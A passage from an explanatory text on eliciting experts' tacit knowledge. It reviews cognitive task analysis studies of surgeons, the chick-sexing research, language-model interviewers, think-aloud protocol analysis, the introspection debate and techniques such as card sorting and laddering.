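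Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons known as outstanding teachers while each taught a colonoscopy to an observing trainee. They told the surgeons to think out loud and to be as thorough as possible about the steps and decisions. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and could add anything left out the first time. An investigator who had reviewed the films then interviewed them with structured probes.

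From those interviews the team drew up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of decisions, such as judging how hard one can push the scope without causing harm. (The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others, but its appendix lists 16, and the percentages fit 16 better.) They then ticked off each item that a surgeon had mentioned in the transcripts of the filmed teaching.

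They scored the steps twice. The first time, a surgeon got credit for just mentioning a step, such as passing the scope through the splenic flexure, a sharp bend in the colon. The second time, the surgeon also had to give some explanation of how to do it. The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the steps, explained 50% of them, and described 43% of the decisions. The other two mentioned 46% and 50% of the steps, explained 30% and 26%, and described 25% and 38% of the decisions. On average, the three left out nearly half of the steps and about 65% of the decisions.

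These numbers depend on the checklist. The team built it from interviews with the same three surgeons, so it omits anything that all three forgot both times, and the true gaps may be larger. On the other hand, it includes items such as obtaining consent and medicating the patient, which a surgeon might skip because the trainee already knows them or can see them happening. Only one analyst did the work, so nobody checked whether a second would have drawn up the same list or scored it the same way.

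Sullivan and colleagues explain the omissions much as Feigenbaum explained shoe-tying, by saying that practice has made the skill automatic and that experts have "literally lost access" to much of what they do. Their data suggest something milder, because every item on the checklist came from the interviews, so at least one of the three surgeons could report each item when interviewed. A surgeon who leaves out a decision while teaching may be unable to recall it without help, or may not have thought it worth saying. The scores don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

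*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a later experiment at the same university, which used a better standard for comparison. Three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. This time, the researchers interviewed three additional surgeons to draw up a "gold standard" list of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. While teaching, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

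These results are close to a figure often stated as a general fact. Yates, Feldon and Clark write in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a description of a conference course, that when experts describe a complex task, they omit about 70% of the decisions they make in it. The surgical studies are consistent with this but are far too small to establish it for experts in general. The 73% is 11 of 15 possible omissions, from three surgeons and five decisions. People can also easily misremember the 70% as a share of the whole procedure, but it covers only decisions, and the same surgeons mentioned about half of the actions.

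In the cricothyrotomy study, the surgeons first described the operation without prompting and covered 44% of the list on average. A skilled interviewer's prompts raised this to 66%. A third of the list was still missing from the typical surgeon's account, and a knowledge engineer would have had to get it from someone else. Sullivan and colleagues chose three surgeons because work in other fields suggested that two to five experts are enough, though they did not know whether this holds for surgery.

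If one surgeon omits a step that another includes, the first may have forgotten to mention it or may do the operation differently. An engineer who merges their accounts without asking could end up with a procedure that none of her experts follows. She should take each difference back to them, preferably with a patient or a film in front of them, and find out the reason for it.

All this is slow. Sullivan and colleagues put the colonoscopy analysis at about 30 hours, and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise captured. Whether it is worth the time depends on whether learners need the missing pieces. In *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, Clark puts the average gain in learning at 45% over instruction based on current methods of task analysis. He advocates the approach, and fuller instructions may help for reasons unrelated to recovering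 automated knowledge. But a gain close to that size would easily justify spending 30 hours on a procedure that a hospital teaches every year.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Most of what the surgeons omitted was knowledge that people can state when asked. Perceptual skills look much harder to elicit this way. A favourite example among philosophers and psychologists is expert chick sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones within hours of hatching. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, notes that in many cases they claim to have no idea how they decide. They look at the chick's rear end and see that it is male or female.

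Egg producers need chicks sexed early because males cost money to feed and lay no eggs. The sexer opens the chick's vent with both thumbs and a finger to expose the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that professionals handle about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy and look at each for less than a second. The five they interviewed said they took two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best.

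Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied how people recognise objects, had tried on and off for almost two decades, without success, to find the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of 18 pictures. Then a newspaper profiled Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson work, interviewed him, and asked him to circle the critical area in each picture.

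Once the two researchers knew where to look, they could see that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched the contrast and showed it to Carlson, who had not stated it as a rule but agreed that it told the sexes apart. Some of the other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they had put part of the knowledge into words. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked the results.

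Biederman and Shiffrar tested how much of the skill the contrast accounted for by giving the 18 pictures to students and faculty members with no experience of chicks. Half of the pictures showed males, so guessing would score 50%. The novices got 60.5% right. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead, compared the male shape to a ball or watermelon and the female shape to an upside-down pine tree or something flat, and gave two sketches of each. When they sorted the pictures again in a new order, they got 84% right. Another group took the test twice without reading anything, and their score fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so seeing the pictures again does not explain the improvement. The five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

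The novices also began to make the professionals' mistakes. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 afterwards. All five professionals misjudged one female whose bead looked rounded because of the angle of the picture, as one would expect if they were relying on the same shape.

This is good evidence against treating "I just see it" as proof that nobody can put a perceptual skill into words. The sexers had real difficulty with a particular kind of question, but Carlson could point to the place that mattered, and people trained to analyse shapes could describe what was there. Asking an expert to mark a picture is an easy thing to try before giving up, and the same would be true of a sound recording or a chart.

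The instructed novices outscored the professionals, but the experiment does not show that a minute of reading can replace years of practice. The pictures were originally chosen to illustrate rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how common each type is, the professionals rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices to 89.8%, still well short of the 98% that sexers achieve at work. With a live chick, a professional can squeeze and release the bead to see its shape better, which is impossible with a picture. Professionals also have to hold each chick and open its vent without injuring it, a thousand times an hour, which the novices never had to do.

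Biederman and Shiffrar also tested the instruction on the same 18 pictures in which they had found the contrast. A stricter test would have used held-out pictures, which played no part in making the rule. They also didn't assign people to the two groups at random, since the readers came from one university and the non-readers from another. The improvement was more than 20 points, so I doubt that either problem accounts for it, but it could easily be smaller on new pictures.

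The sheet also leaves out the "types" that the sexers spent most of their training learning. One sexer put the number at 45 for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers judge the common cases by the shape of the bead and recognise the rare ones by comparing them with types they have seen before. Hatcheries paid for accuracy on these rare cases. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for every correct chick and charged 35 cents for every error. A sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything, so the instructed novices, who were right 84% of the time, would have lost money.

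### Language models as interviewers

If one hour of expertise takes 30 hours to capture, it may be worth trying a language model as the interviewer. It can keep generating follow-up questions and talk to many people in a company.

Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built such an interviewer to document tables of company data. The program asks an employee a question about a table and updates its written description. It then scores the description out of ten, lists what is missing, and either asks another question or moves on to a colleague someone has mentioned. Over 864 trials, they report 94.9% "full-knowledge recall", often without the program speaking to the one employee who knew everything.

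The employees in these trials were language models too. The researchers gave each one a written background that included a job, a personality and the facts about the table that this person was supposed to know. Each simulated employee's knowledge was therefore already in words before the interview began, and the interviewer had to find out who knew what. Large organisations do have this problem, but Ray's was different, because he had probably never put his rule about the heating pump into words until somebody asked him about August.

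The 94.9% figure is also weaker than it sounds, because a trial counted as full recall if the final description mentioned every column of the table, and the interviewer knew the columns from the start. Another language model compared the descriptions with the original text and gave them mixed scores, averaging 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.65 for coherence. The trials used GPT-4o mini, a small model now well out of date. A current one would very likely ask better questions, but it would still need real experts to answer them. Zuin and colleagues say they have begun using the system with employees at their own company, Kunumi, and that preliminary results show better documentation.

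*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a way for energy companies to capture the know-how of senior engineers who are about to retire. The engineers would give structured interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, based on cognitive task analysis, and think aloud while working on real or simulated problems. A language model would then extract facts, decision criteria, warning patterns and lessons learned from the transcripts. Each expert would approve the extracted items before they entered the knowledge base, which other staff could then question in ordinary language. Cervera has not yet reported any results. He expects 78 to 85% accuracy on factual claims, a figure he extrapolates from other systems that answer questions from stored documents.

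Having the expert approve each item is a sensible way to catch things the model invents, but it is much less reliable for catching omissions, because a surgeon who forgets to mention a decision while teaching can easily fail to notice that it is missing from a list. Researchers could adapt the cricothyrotomy study to test language models as interviewers. They could have a model question one group of surgeons and build the checklist from interviews with another group. They could then see whether the model's prompts raise the share of steps described by as much as a human interviewer's did, from 44% to 66%.

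## Recording experts as they think aloud

When the engineer asked Ray about a pump he had left running last August, he had to remember what he was thinking, and he'd had months to make his account sound sensible. She can avoid both problems by asking him to say his thoughts aloud while he works and recording him. The word-for-word record of what he says is called a think-aloud protocol. Protocol analysis is the method of collecting such records and coding them to test a model of how people do the task.

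Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had used think-aloud protocols since the late 1950s. He and Allen Newell compared what people said while solving logic problems with the steps of their program, the General Problem Solver. Many psychologists distrusted verbal reports, meaning anything people say about their own thinking during or after a task. Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that a spoken thought is a measurement, like a reaction time or an eye movement. A researcher can use it without assuming it is true, but needs a theory of how the person came to say it, just as anyone who weighs things needs some theory of how the balance works.

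### From the recording to the codes

The standard procedure comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Protocol Analysis* (1993), a revised edition of their 1984 book. The knowledge engineer asks the expert to say everything he is thinking from the moment he sees the problem, as if he were alone in the room and talking to himself. She tells him not to plan or explain what he says. Experts find it hard not to explain, because most of them have trained newcomers, and they may slip into teaching with phrases such as "what you want to do here is".

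The expert first practises on an unrelated task, such as multiplying two numbers in his head or counting the windows in a house he used to live in. Multiplying gives him practice in saying thoughts that are already in words, while counting windows gives him practice in putting a mental picture into words. If he starts to explain his thoughts rather than just say them, the engineer can correct him without interrupting his work on the real problem.

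During the task, the researcher sits out of the expert's line of sight and says almost nothing. If he goes quiet for more than a few seconds, she says "keep talking". She doesn't ask "what are you looking at?" or "why that one?", because either question reveals what she thinks is important and may change what he does next.

The transcript should include pauses, grunts and abandoned sentences, with timestamps, and note whatever the expert touched or looked at. The engineer then divides it into segments of one thought each, usually a clause or less. She does this before coding the segments, so that she isn't tempted to divide sentences to suit her theory.

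Before reading the transcripts, the researcher works out from the task what a person could notice, suspect, rule out or do, and defines a code for each. If she made up the codes while reading, she could find a pattern in almost anything. She can try out a draft of the codes on one transcript, as long as she leaves that transcript out of the results.

A second person then codes the same segments independently. Suppose the two coders agree on 80 of 100 segments, and both use four codes in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30 of the segments. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.71. A low kappa usually means that the definitions of the codes overlap. A high kappa shows that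 the two coders interpreted the expert's words the same way, but those words may still be an incomplete account of his thinking.

Finally, the engineer compares the coded protocol with a model of the task, a procedure explicit enough to predict what the expert will attend to next. She uses the expert's departures from the model to decide what to change in it.

### Ray and the weak pump

Suppose the engineer visits the waterworks on a morning when one pump is delivering too little water, and Ray says very little. Her five codes are reading a sign, suggesting a fault, excluding a fault, concluding and acting. Her model is the fault chart in the manual, which lists checks for a half-closed outlet valve, a blocked strainer on the inlet, air leaking into the inlet pipe and a worn impeller, in that order.

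| Line | Ray's words | Code | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Flow's forty. Should be sixty." | Reading | Flow is low |
| 2 | "Amps are down as well." | Reading | Motor current is low |
| 3 | "So nothing's jammed." | Excluding | Jammed pump |
| 4 | "Air getting in, or the strainer." | Suggesting | Air leak, blocked strainer |
| 5 | "Inlet pressure's right down." | Reading | Inlet pressure is very low |
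| 6 | "Strainer, then." | Concluding | Blocked strainer |
| 7 | "Hm. Yeah." (He has his ear near the casing.) | None fits | Unknown |
| 8 | "Shut it off and clean it." | Acting | Stop pump, clean strainer |

By joining each conclusion to the readings just before it, the engineer gets four candidate rules:

- If flow is low and motor current is low, the pump is not jammed.
- If flow is low and the pump is not jammed, suspect an air leak or a blocked strainer.
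- If the suspects are an air leak and a blocked strainer, and inlet pressure is very low, the strainer is blocked.
- If the strainer is blocked, stop the pump and clean it.

These rules are a lot to get from half a minute of talk, and the third is more useful than anything in the chart because it separates two faults that both reduce the flow. But the protocol doesn't establish exactly which conditions the rules need. Ray may have ruled out a jam from the current alone, which would make one of the first rule's conditions unnecessary. The imaginary technician in *Modeling Expertise* left an observer with the same uncertainty, and Ray's "so" only partly removes it. The engineer can find out by recording him on a pump with normal flow and low current.

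She also doesn't know how low "right down" is, or what Ray heard in line 7. He may have heard the rattle of a starved pump, and he may rely on it more than on the gauge. He doesn't say when he would leave a pump running with a dirty strainer because the town needs the water.

The most serious gap is that Ray never mentions the outlet valve, which she notices only because she has the chart. He might have forgotten it, or he might have glanced at it as he walked in and seen that it was open. If she leaves it out of the rules, the program will eventually recommend cleaning a strainer when the valve is half shut. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", so if a step is missing from the protocol, that is not evidence that the expert skipped it.

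As soon as Ray has finished, she can ask what he remembers thinking when he put his ear to the casing. This is better than asking why he listened, because he could answer that without remembering anything.

Protocols of more academic work have the same kind of gap. *Modeling Expertise* describes the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld thinking aloud for his students about how the roots of two polynomials are related when their coefficients are the same but in reverse order. He tried simpler cases. He looked at the roots of a pair of quadratics and dropped them, saying "I don't really see anything that I can push or that'll generalize." He then tried linear equations. The root of ax + b = 0 is −b/a and the root of bx + a = 0 is −a/b, so each is the reciprocal of the other. This is true of the quadratics too, but it is hard to see from the usual formula for their roots. His students could copy the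 strategy of trying simpler cases, but they could not learn from his words how he knew which roots were worth more thought.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon explain these gaps with a simple theory of memory. At any moment a person attends to only a few things, perhaps four, which they hold in short-term memory and can report directly. Some of these also reach long-term memory, and the person may be able to retrieve them later, with errors. Questioning can't recover anything the person never attended to, because it never entered either store.

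If you multiply 17 by 45 in your head, you will probably notice 7 times 45, a carried 3, the intermediate result of 315 and the final 765, and you could say each of them as it comes. But if you add 3 and 4, you can't report how you got 7, because the answer comes straight from memory. Ericsson and Simon expected protocols to show steps of about a second or two and nothing finer. Recognising a familiar thing takes perhaps a tenth of a second, and only the result reaches attention. With practice, longer processes also stop leaving intermediate results to report, as in Feigenbaum's example of tying shoes.

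Ericsson and Simon also sort reports into three levels by how much extra work they demand. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person only has to say it aloud. At Level 2, the thought is a picture, a sound or a position, and the person has to find words for it. This takes time, so Ericsson and Simon predict that the person will work more slowly but have the same sequence of thoughts. At Level 3, the person has to select, explain or infer something they would not otherwise have attended to. Asking for reasons usually requires this. To answer, the person has to think new thoughts, which may change what they do next and may be guesses about what they did before.

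The theory is about human memory, so it is no reason to trust the chain of thought that a language model writes before its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares this chain of thought to the unreliable self-explanations that psychologists have documented in people.

### Whether talking changes the work

If speaking changed how Ray diagnosed the pump, the engineer would have an accurate record of a method Ray doesn't normally use. Researchers test for this by comparing people who think aloud with people who do the same task in silence.

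In an experiment reviewed by Ericsson and Simon, Karpf had 40 people think aloud while working out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, determined the right answer. They solved as many problems as 20 people who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. The theory predicts this result for Level 2, since the features were visual but easy to name. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while looking for proofs in logic with 64 who had worked silently on the same problems at Yale. Both groups tried much the same steps, including the same dead ends, about equally often. This is stronger evidence than equal scores that thinking aloud leaves people's methods largely unchanged, because people can reach the same answer in different ways.

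Asking for reasons, by contrast, can improve performance. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Some of them had to state a reason for every move while practising with two to five disks. They used fewer moves than the others, and later did much better with six disks. In a follow-up, Wilder and Harvey found that people who stated their reasons silently to themselves improved as much as those who spoke, so the improvement came from having to find a reason, not from talking.

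That is welcome in a classroom, but it should worry an engineer who wants to record an expert's normal method. In one of the few experiments with skilled people, Baranowski had clinical psychologists judge two series of cases. During the second, he questioned some of them whenever he thought a judgment needed more explanation. Those he questioned took two to three times as long as they had in silence. A formula fitted to their judgments in one series also predicted their judgments in the other less well than such a formula did for colleagues who had worked silently both times. The questions had apparently changed how they weighed the evidence.

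*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud without describing or explaining had no detectable average effect on accuracy. Its correlation with performance was −0.03, which would account for less than a thousandth of the variation in scores. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than people who worked silently. Both kinds of talking tended to slow the work.

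Ericsson helped invent the method that this analysis supports, but the main result rests on comparisons that many other researchers made. A more important limit is that an average effect near zero can include both tasks that talking helps and tasks that it harms. Some studies have found that people are worse at recognising faces, or at solving puzzles that need a sudden insight, when they put their thoughts into words. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since Ray would still get full marks if he found the blocked strainer by reading gauges when he would normally have listened to the casing.

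### The case against asking people why

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices, and that they explain themselves with plausible theories. Ericsson and Simon's article, published three years later, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion.

In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether the position could have affected them, virtually everyone denied it.

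An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows went further by comparing people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women read the file of an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence someone.

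| Judgment | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects. On the other three judgments, the readers were no better than chance, though they still agreed closely with the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same everyday theories about what influences people. They proposed that even an accurate report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This standard is useful for knowledge engineers too. If a colleague who has never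 seen Ray work could have given the same account of his method, the account may have come from the manual.

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. Without a definition, a defender of their claim can call anything people report correctly a result instead of a process. Smith and Miller also argued that several of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests, and when they reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data, they found clear evidence that people had some access to the causes of their judgments. Another reason to be wary of the correlations above is that each compares group averages for just five details. One unusual detail could change a correlation a lot, and averages can hide individuals who knew quite well what had swayed them. Smith and Miller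 wanted researchers to study when people have access to their mental processes instead of asking whether they do.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that shoppers might have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking silly. They also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

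Ericsson and Simon replied that many of the experimenters' questions were about causes, asked after the event, and that participants could not have answered them from memory. The effect of position, for example, shows up only when someone adds up the choices of 52 people. A shopper may never have thought about left or right, so she had no such thought to report. Similarly, a reader who saw the file with the spilled coffee can't remember how she would have rated the applicant without that detail. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also holds that sceptics about the stocking experiment have misunderstood what introspection is supposed to reveal.

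Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and often what intermediate results they have reached. Ericsson and Simon expect a protocol to contain exactly those things. They do interpret one experiment differently. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most of them soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third later mentioned the hint. Nisbett and Wilson take this as evidence that people don't know what influenced them. Ericsson and Simon add that everyone who remembered reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, while those who remembered it coming all at once did not.

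However, the reply doesn't explain why the shoppers talked about the knit and sheerness of identical stockings instead of saying that they didn't know. Later experiments suggest that people can give unfounded reasons within moments of a choice. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) describe having people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapping the photographs and asking for reasons. Many people didn't notice and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. An expert who is asked "why did you do that?" may also give reasons that didn't guide the decision.

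### Card sorting and the sugar factory

Protocol analysis would face a harder problem if people could acquire a skill without ever attending to what they had learned. Several early experiments seemed to show that they could, but some of the effects disappeared when researchers looked at how the experimenters had counted.

In one experiment, Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were using each time. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of cards in the right pile but stated a correct or nearly correct rule only 48.4% of the time. People seemed to know more than they could say, but Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment and pointed out that guessing could account for the gap. With two piles, a guess is right half the time. If people knew the answer for a fraction k of the cards and guessed the rest, then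 k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718, so k is 43.6%, slightly less than the share of correct rules. Dulany and O'Connell also found that people sorted a card against their stated rule in only 11 of 34,408 trials.

The more durable example comes from Oxford. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people manage a simulated sugar factory. At each turn the manager chose a workforce of between 100 and 1,200, and the computer reported how much sugar the factory had made. The target was 9,000 tons. The managers did not know the formula behind it. With workers in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, it was

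new output = 2 × workforce − previous output,

with a random error of up to 1,000 tons either way.

The factory is confusing because the same action has different results. Suppose the last output was 6,000 tons and the manager hires 800 workers. Ignoring the random error, the factory makes 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons. If she keeps the same 800 workers, output falls back to 2 × 8 − 10 = 6, or 6,000 tons. But someone who knew the formula could state a good policy in one sentence: take the number halfway between the last output and the target, in thousands of tons, and hire that many hundred workers.

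People got better at controlling the factory with practice, but no better at answering written questions about it afterwards. When Berry and Broadbent explained how the system worked, people's answers improved, but their control improved only if they also had to talk while they worked. Talking without the explanation made no difference to control or answers.

For a knowledge engineer, these results suggest that a manager can be good at the job without being able to describe the factory, and that a correct description may not help a newcomer much unless she has to think aloud while using it. The people who controlled the factory best also tended to give worse answers than those who controlled it badly. Many psychologists took this as evidence for two kinds of learning, one conscious and one not, that might work against each other.

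A simpler explanation came about a decade later. A good manager keeps the factory near its target, so she sees fewer combinations of workforce and output than a bad manager, whose output varies widely. The questions were about what would happen in particular combinations, so the bad manager was more likely to have seen the answers. Two experiments supported this. Better managers had seen fewer combinations, and people who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly. The good managers may have been able to report a fair amount about the situations they knew, but most of the questions were about others.

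This accounts for the negative correlation, but not for all of Berry and Broadbent's findings, such as the failure of a correct explanation to improve control. Later researchers therefore tried to find out when people's skill at a task doesn't match what they can say about it. Sanderson (1989), in *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, ran four experiments on this in which people had to discover the form of equations by trial and error. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) used the sugar factory task again and discussed how hard it is to establish whether someone's knowledge is explicit. A person who remembers that 800 workers was about right after an output of 7,000 will look ignorant if asked for the general formula, but not if asked about that one situation.

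Experts may know little about situations they rarely meet, so a knowledge engineer can ask about the ones they meet in their work. Someone who has kept a pump in good condition for twenty years may know less about its last hour before failure than a colleague whose carelessness has ruined three pumps.

An engineer should also give an expert's written account to another person, since this can reveal what the account omits. In a study that Ericsson and Simon describe, Wilson had people learn to sort examples of a concept and write down their rule, in about eight words on average. A week later, the learners sorted again from their own descriptions, and strangers sorted from the same descriptions. The learners' new sorting agreed more closely with the strangers' than with their own original sorting. The learners had evidently left out something they knew when they wrote the descriptions, but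 not much, since all the sortings were fairly similar.

### Choosing tasks for thinking aloud

Thinking aloud works best on problems that take minutes rather than seconds, involve things with names or numbers, and are unfamiliar enough that the expert has to work them out. Examples include tracing an awkward fault, planning a shift, finding a proof and designing a program. In each, the expert reaches a series of intermediate results, which a protocol records well.

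Thinking aloud works poorly for skills that consist of recognising something or moving well. A chick sexer would just say "male" or "female" for each chick, without explaining how they could tell. The engineer learns more about such skills from marked pictures, or from sorting and rating tasks that don't require the expert to explain their judgements.

Many jobs contain both kinds of skill, and the balance shifts with experience. Ray's protocol had eight lines because he had met this fault many times. The engineer would get more from Ray by giving him a fault that even he finds difficult. She must then check whether the rules he uses on difficult faults also describe what he does on ordinary ones, since he may skip most of the reasoning when he recognises the answer.

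The engineer should mark where the expert stops talking. Ericsson and Simon found that people tend to go quiet when the work becomes demanding, because they have no attention to spare for speech. The expert may therefore make his most important decision during a pause. The engineer has only a short time after the task to ask what he was thinking before he begins to reconstruct it instead of remembering it.

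Some experts can't think aloud because their job already requires them to speak. A doctor can't voice suspicions in front of a patient, and a fire commander has to talk on the radio. The engineer can instead record them working, play the recording back straight afterwards, and ask what they remember thinking at each point. This yields less than a live protocol, and some of what the experts report will be inference rather than memory, but the questions are about a particular case that they still partly remember.

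## Sorting, rating and other indirect tasks

A chick sexer who can say only "male" or "female" can still sort pictures of chicks into piles, and a knowledge engineer can learn something from the piles. Hoffman and colleagues call sorting a contrived task. In such tasks, the expert sorts, compares, rates or requests information, and the engineer works out the rules from what the expert does.

### Card sorting

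The engineer writes the name of one thing, such as a rock, a fault or a disease, on each card. The expert puts the cards into piles and names each pile. Then he sorts the same cards again on a different basis, and continues until he can't think of another basis. The engineer needs to know the vocabulary beforehand, but not much else.

Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise* describes a geologist who sorted 18 igneous rocks seven times: by grain size, colour, whether the rock had set underground or at the surface, olivine, quartz, silica and density. This gave each rock a seven-part description, which the engineer could turn into a rule. For example, a rock is andesite if it is fine-grained, medium in colour and density, formed at the surface and free of olivine, possibly contains quartz, and has less than 68% silica.

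Shadbolt points out that many of these conditions may be redundant, since a fine-grained rock will have formed at the surface. In the geologist's sort, andesite is the only one of the 18 rocks that is both fine-grained and of medium density, so those two conditions are enough to identify it. But the shorter rule is safe only if the program is used on just those 18 rocks.

The engineer can also use the piles to see where to ask more questions. Dunite, lherzolite and peridotite landed together in all seven sorts, so no rule made from these sorts could separate them. Geologists treat the first two as varieties of peridotite, so the cards included both a class and its members. Rhyolite went into both the pile for coarse rocks and the pile for rocks formed at the surface, which contradicts the link between fine grain and formation at the surface. Somebody probably misplaced a card or miscopied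 a number. An engineer could spot the contradiction much more easily in a table than in an hour of talk.

Sorting is quick, and it works with X-rays or photographs as well as words. Its main weakness is that an expert may change what they mean by a category partway through, or simplify the category and leave out important exceptions. Shadbolt recommends recording the session, because experts make useful asides while they sort.

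### Laddering

A card sort puts every card on the same level, but experts often think in kinds and sub-kinds. An engineer can map these by laddering. *Laddering* (Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues, 1994) describes this as a structured way of questioning that establishes a hierarchy of concepts. The engineer starts from one item and uses a few fixed prompts. She asks for examples of it to move down the hierarchy, for alternatives to move sideways, and for what several items have in common to move up. At any point she can ask how the expert recognises an item, or what the key difference is between two of them. She draws the hierarchy as they go, so that both can see what is missing.

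In a session that Shadbolt reproduces, the engineer asked a geologist how to recognise dacite. The geologist began to explain how to examine any rock, and she had to stop him and ask what grain size dacite has. He said it was medium. She asked for other medium-grained rocks, then for the alternatives to medium grain, then for examples of those. When she asked for the key difference between dolerite and granodiorite, he said it was quartz, which gave her a second way to divide all the rocks. The finished hierarchy produced rules such as "if the rock is medium-grained and intermediate in quartz, it may be dacite".

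The answers were less reliable than the hierarchy suggests. In the laddering session dacite was medium-grained and andesite was high in quartz, while in the card sort dacite was fine-grained and andesite only possibly contained quartz. An engineer who had used only one technique would have missed these conflicts, which can be resolved only by going back and asking, preferably with the rocks present.

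### Limiting information and time

Sorting and laddering show how an expert divides up a subject, but not what he would check first. To learn that, the engineer can withhold information until the expert asks for it, as in the game of twenty questions. She prepares a case and a sheet of answers, and tells him only that there is a problem to solve. His questions and their order indicate how he narrows the problem down.

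Schweickert, Burton and colleagues used question sessions, an interview and a card sort with experts on lighting for industrial inspection (*Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, 1987). Two knowledge engineers independently worked out rules from the interviews and from the question sessions.

Shadbolt gives part of a session on the same subject. The expert asked about the industry, the size of the object, how many surfaces needed inspecting and how many kinds of fault the inspector was looking for. He learned that the fault was a pencil mark about half an inch long, and asked what colour the wood was. When told it was dark, he said at once that there was a contrast problem and that he would see whether the graphite reflected light. From this, the engineer could write a rule that a black fault on a dark object makes contrast a problem. She also learned that this expert asks about the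 object before the fault, which matters because users may distrust a program that asks sensible questions in a strange order.

The engineer has to know the subject well enough to answer unexpected questions, and each case covers only a small part of it. Shadbolt suggests having a second expert play a client who telephones for advice. The second expert can invent realistic cases and answer questions about them, although experts sometimes test each other with extremely difficult cases.

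The engineer can also limit Ray's time. If she lets him see a pump's gauges for ten seconds and then covers them, what he remembers suggests where he looked first. This is reasonable for a job that people sometimes do in a hurry. But if Ray usually takes five minutes over a pump, he may invent a shortcut, and she will have recorded a method he doesn't normally use.

### The repertory grid

The most elaborate of these techniques came from psychotherapy. George Kelly, an American clinical psychologist, published it in the 1950s as a way to find out how his clients saw the people in their lives. He thought people make sense of the world through contrasts, which he called constructs. A client who describes her sister as kind may mean kind rather than cruel, or kind rather than honest, and the therapist can't tell which from the word alone. So Kelly asked clients to consider people they knew three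 at a time, perhaps a mother, a boss and a friend, and say how two of them were alike and different from the third. The answer gave him both ends of the contrast in the client's own words.

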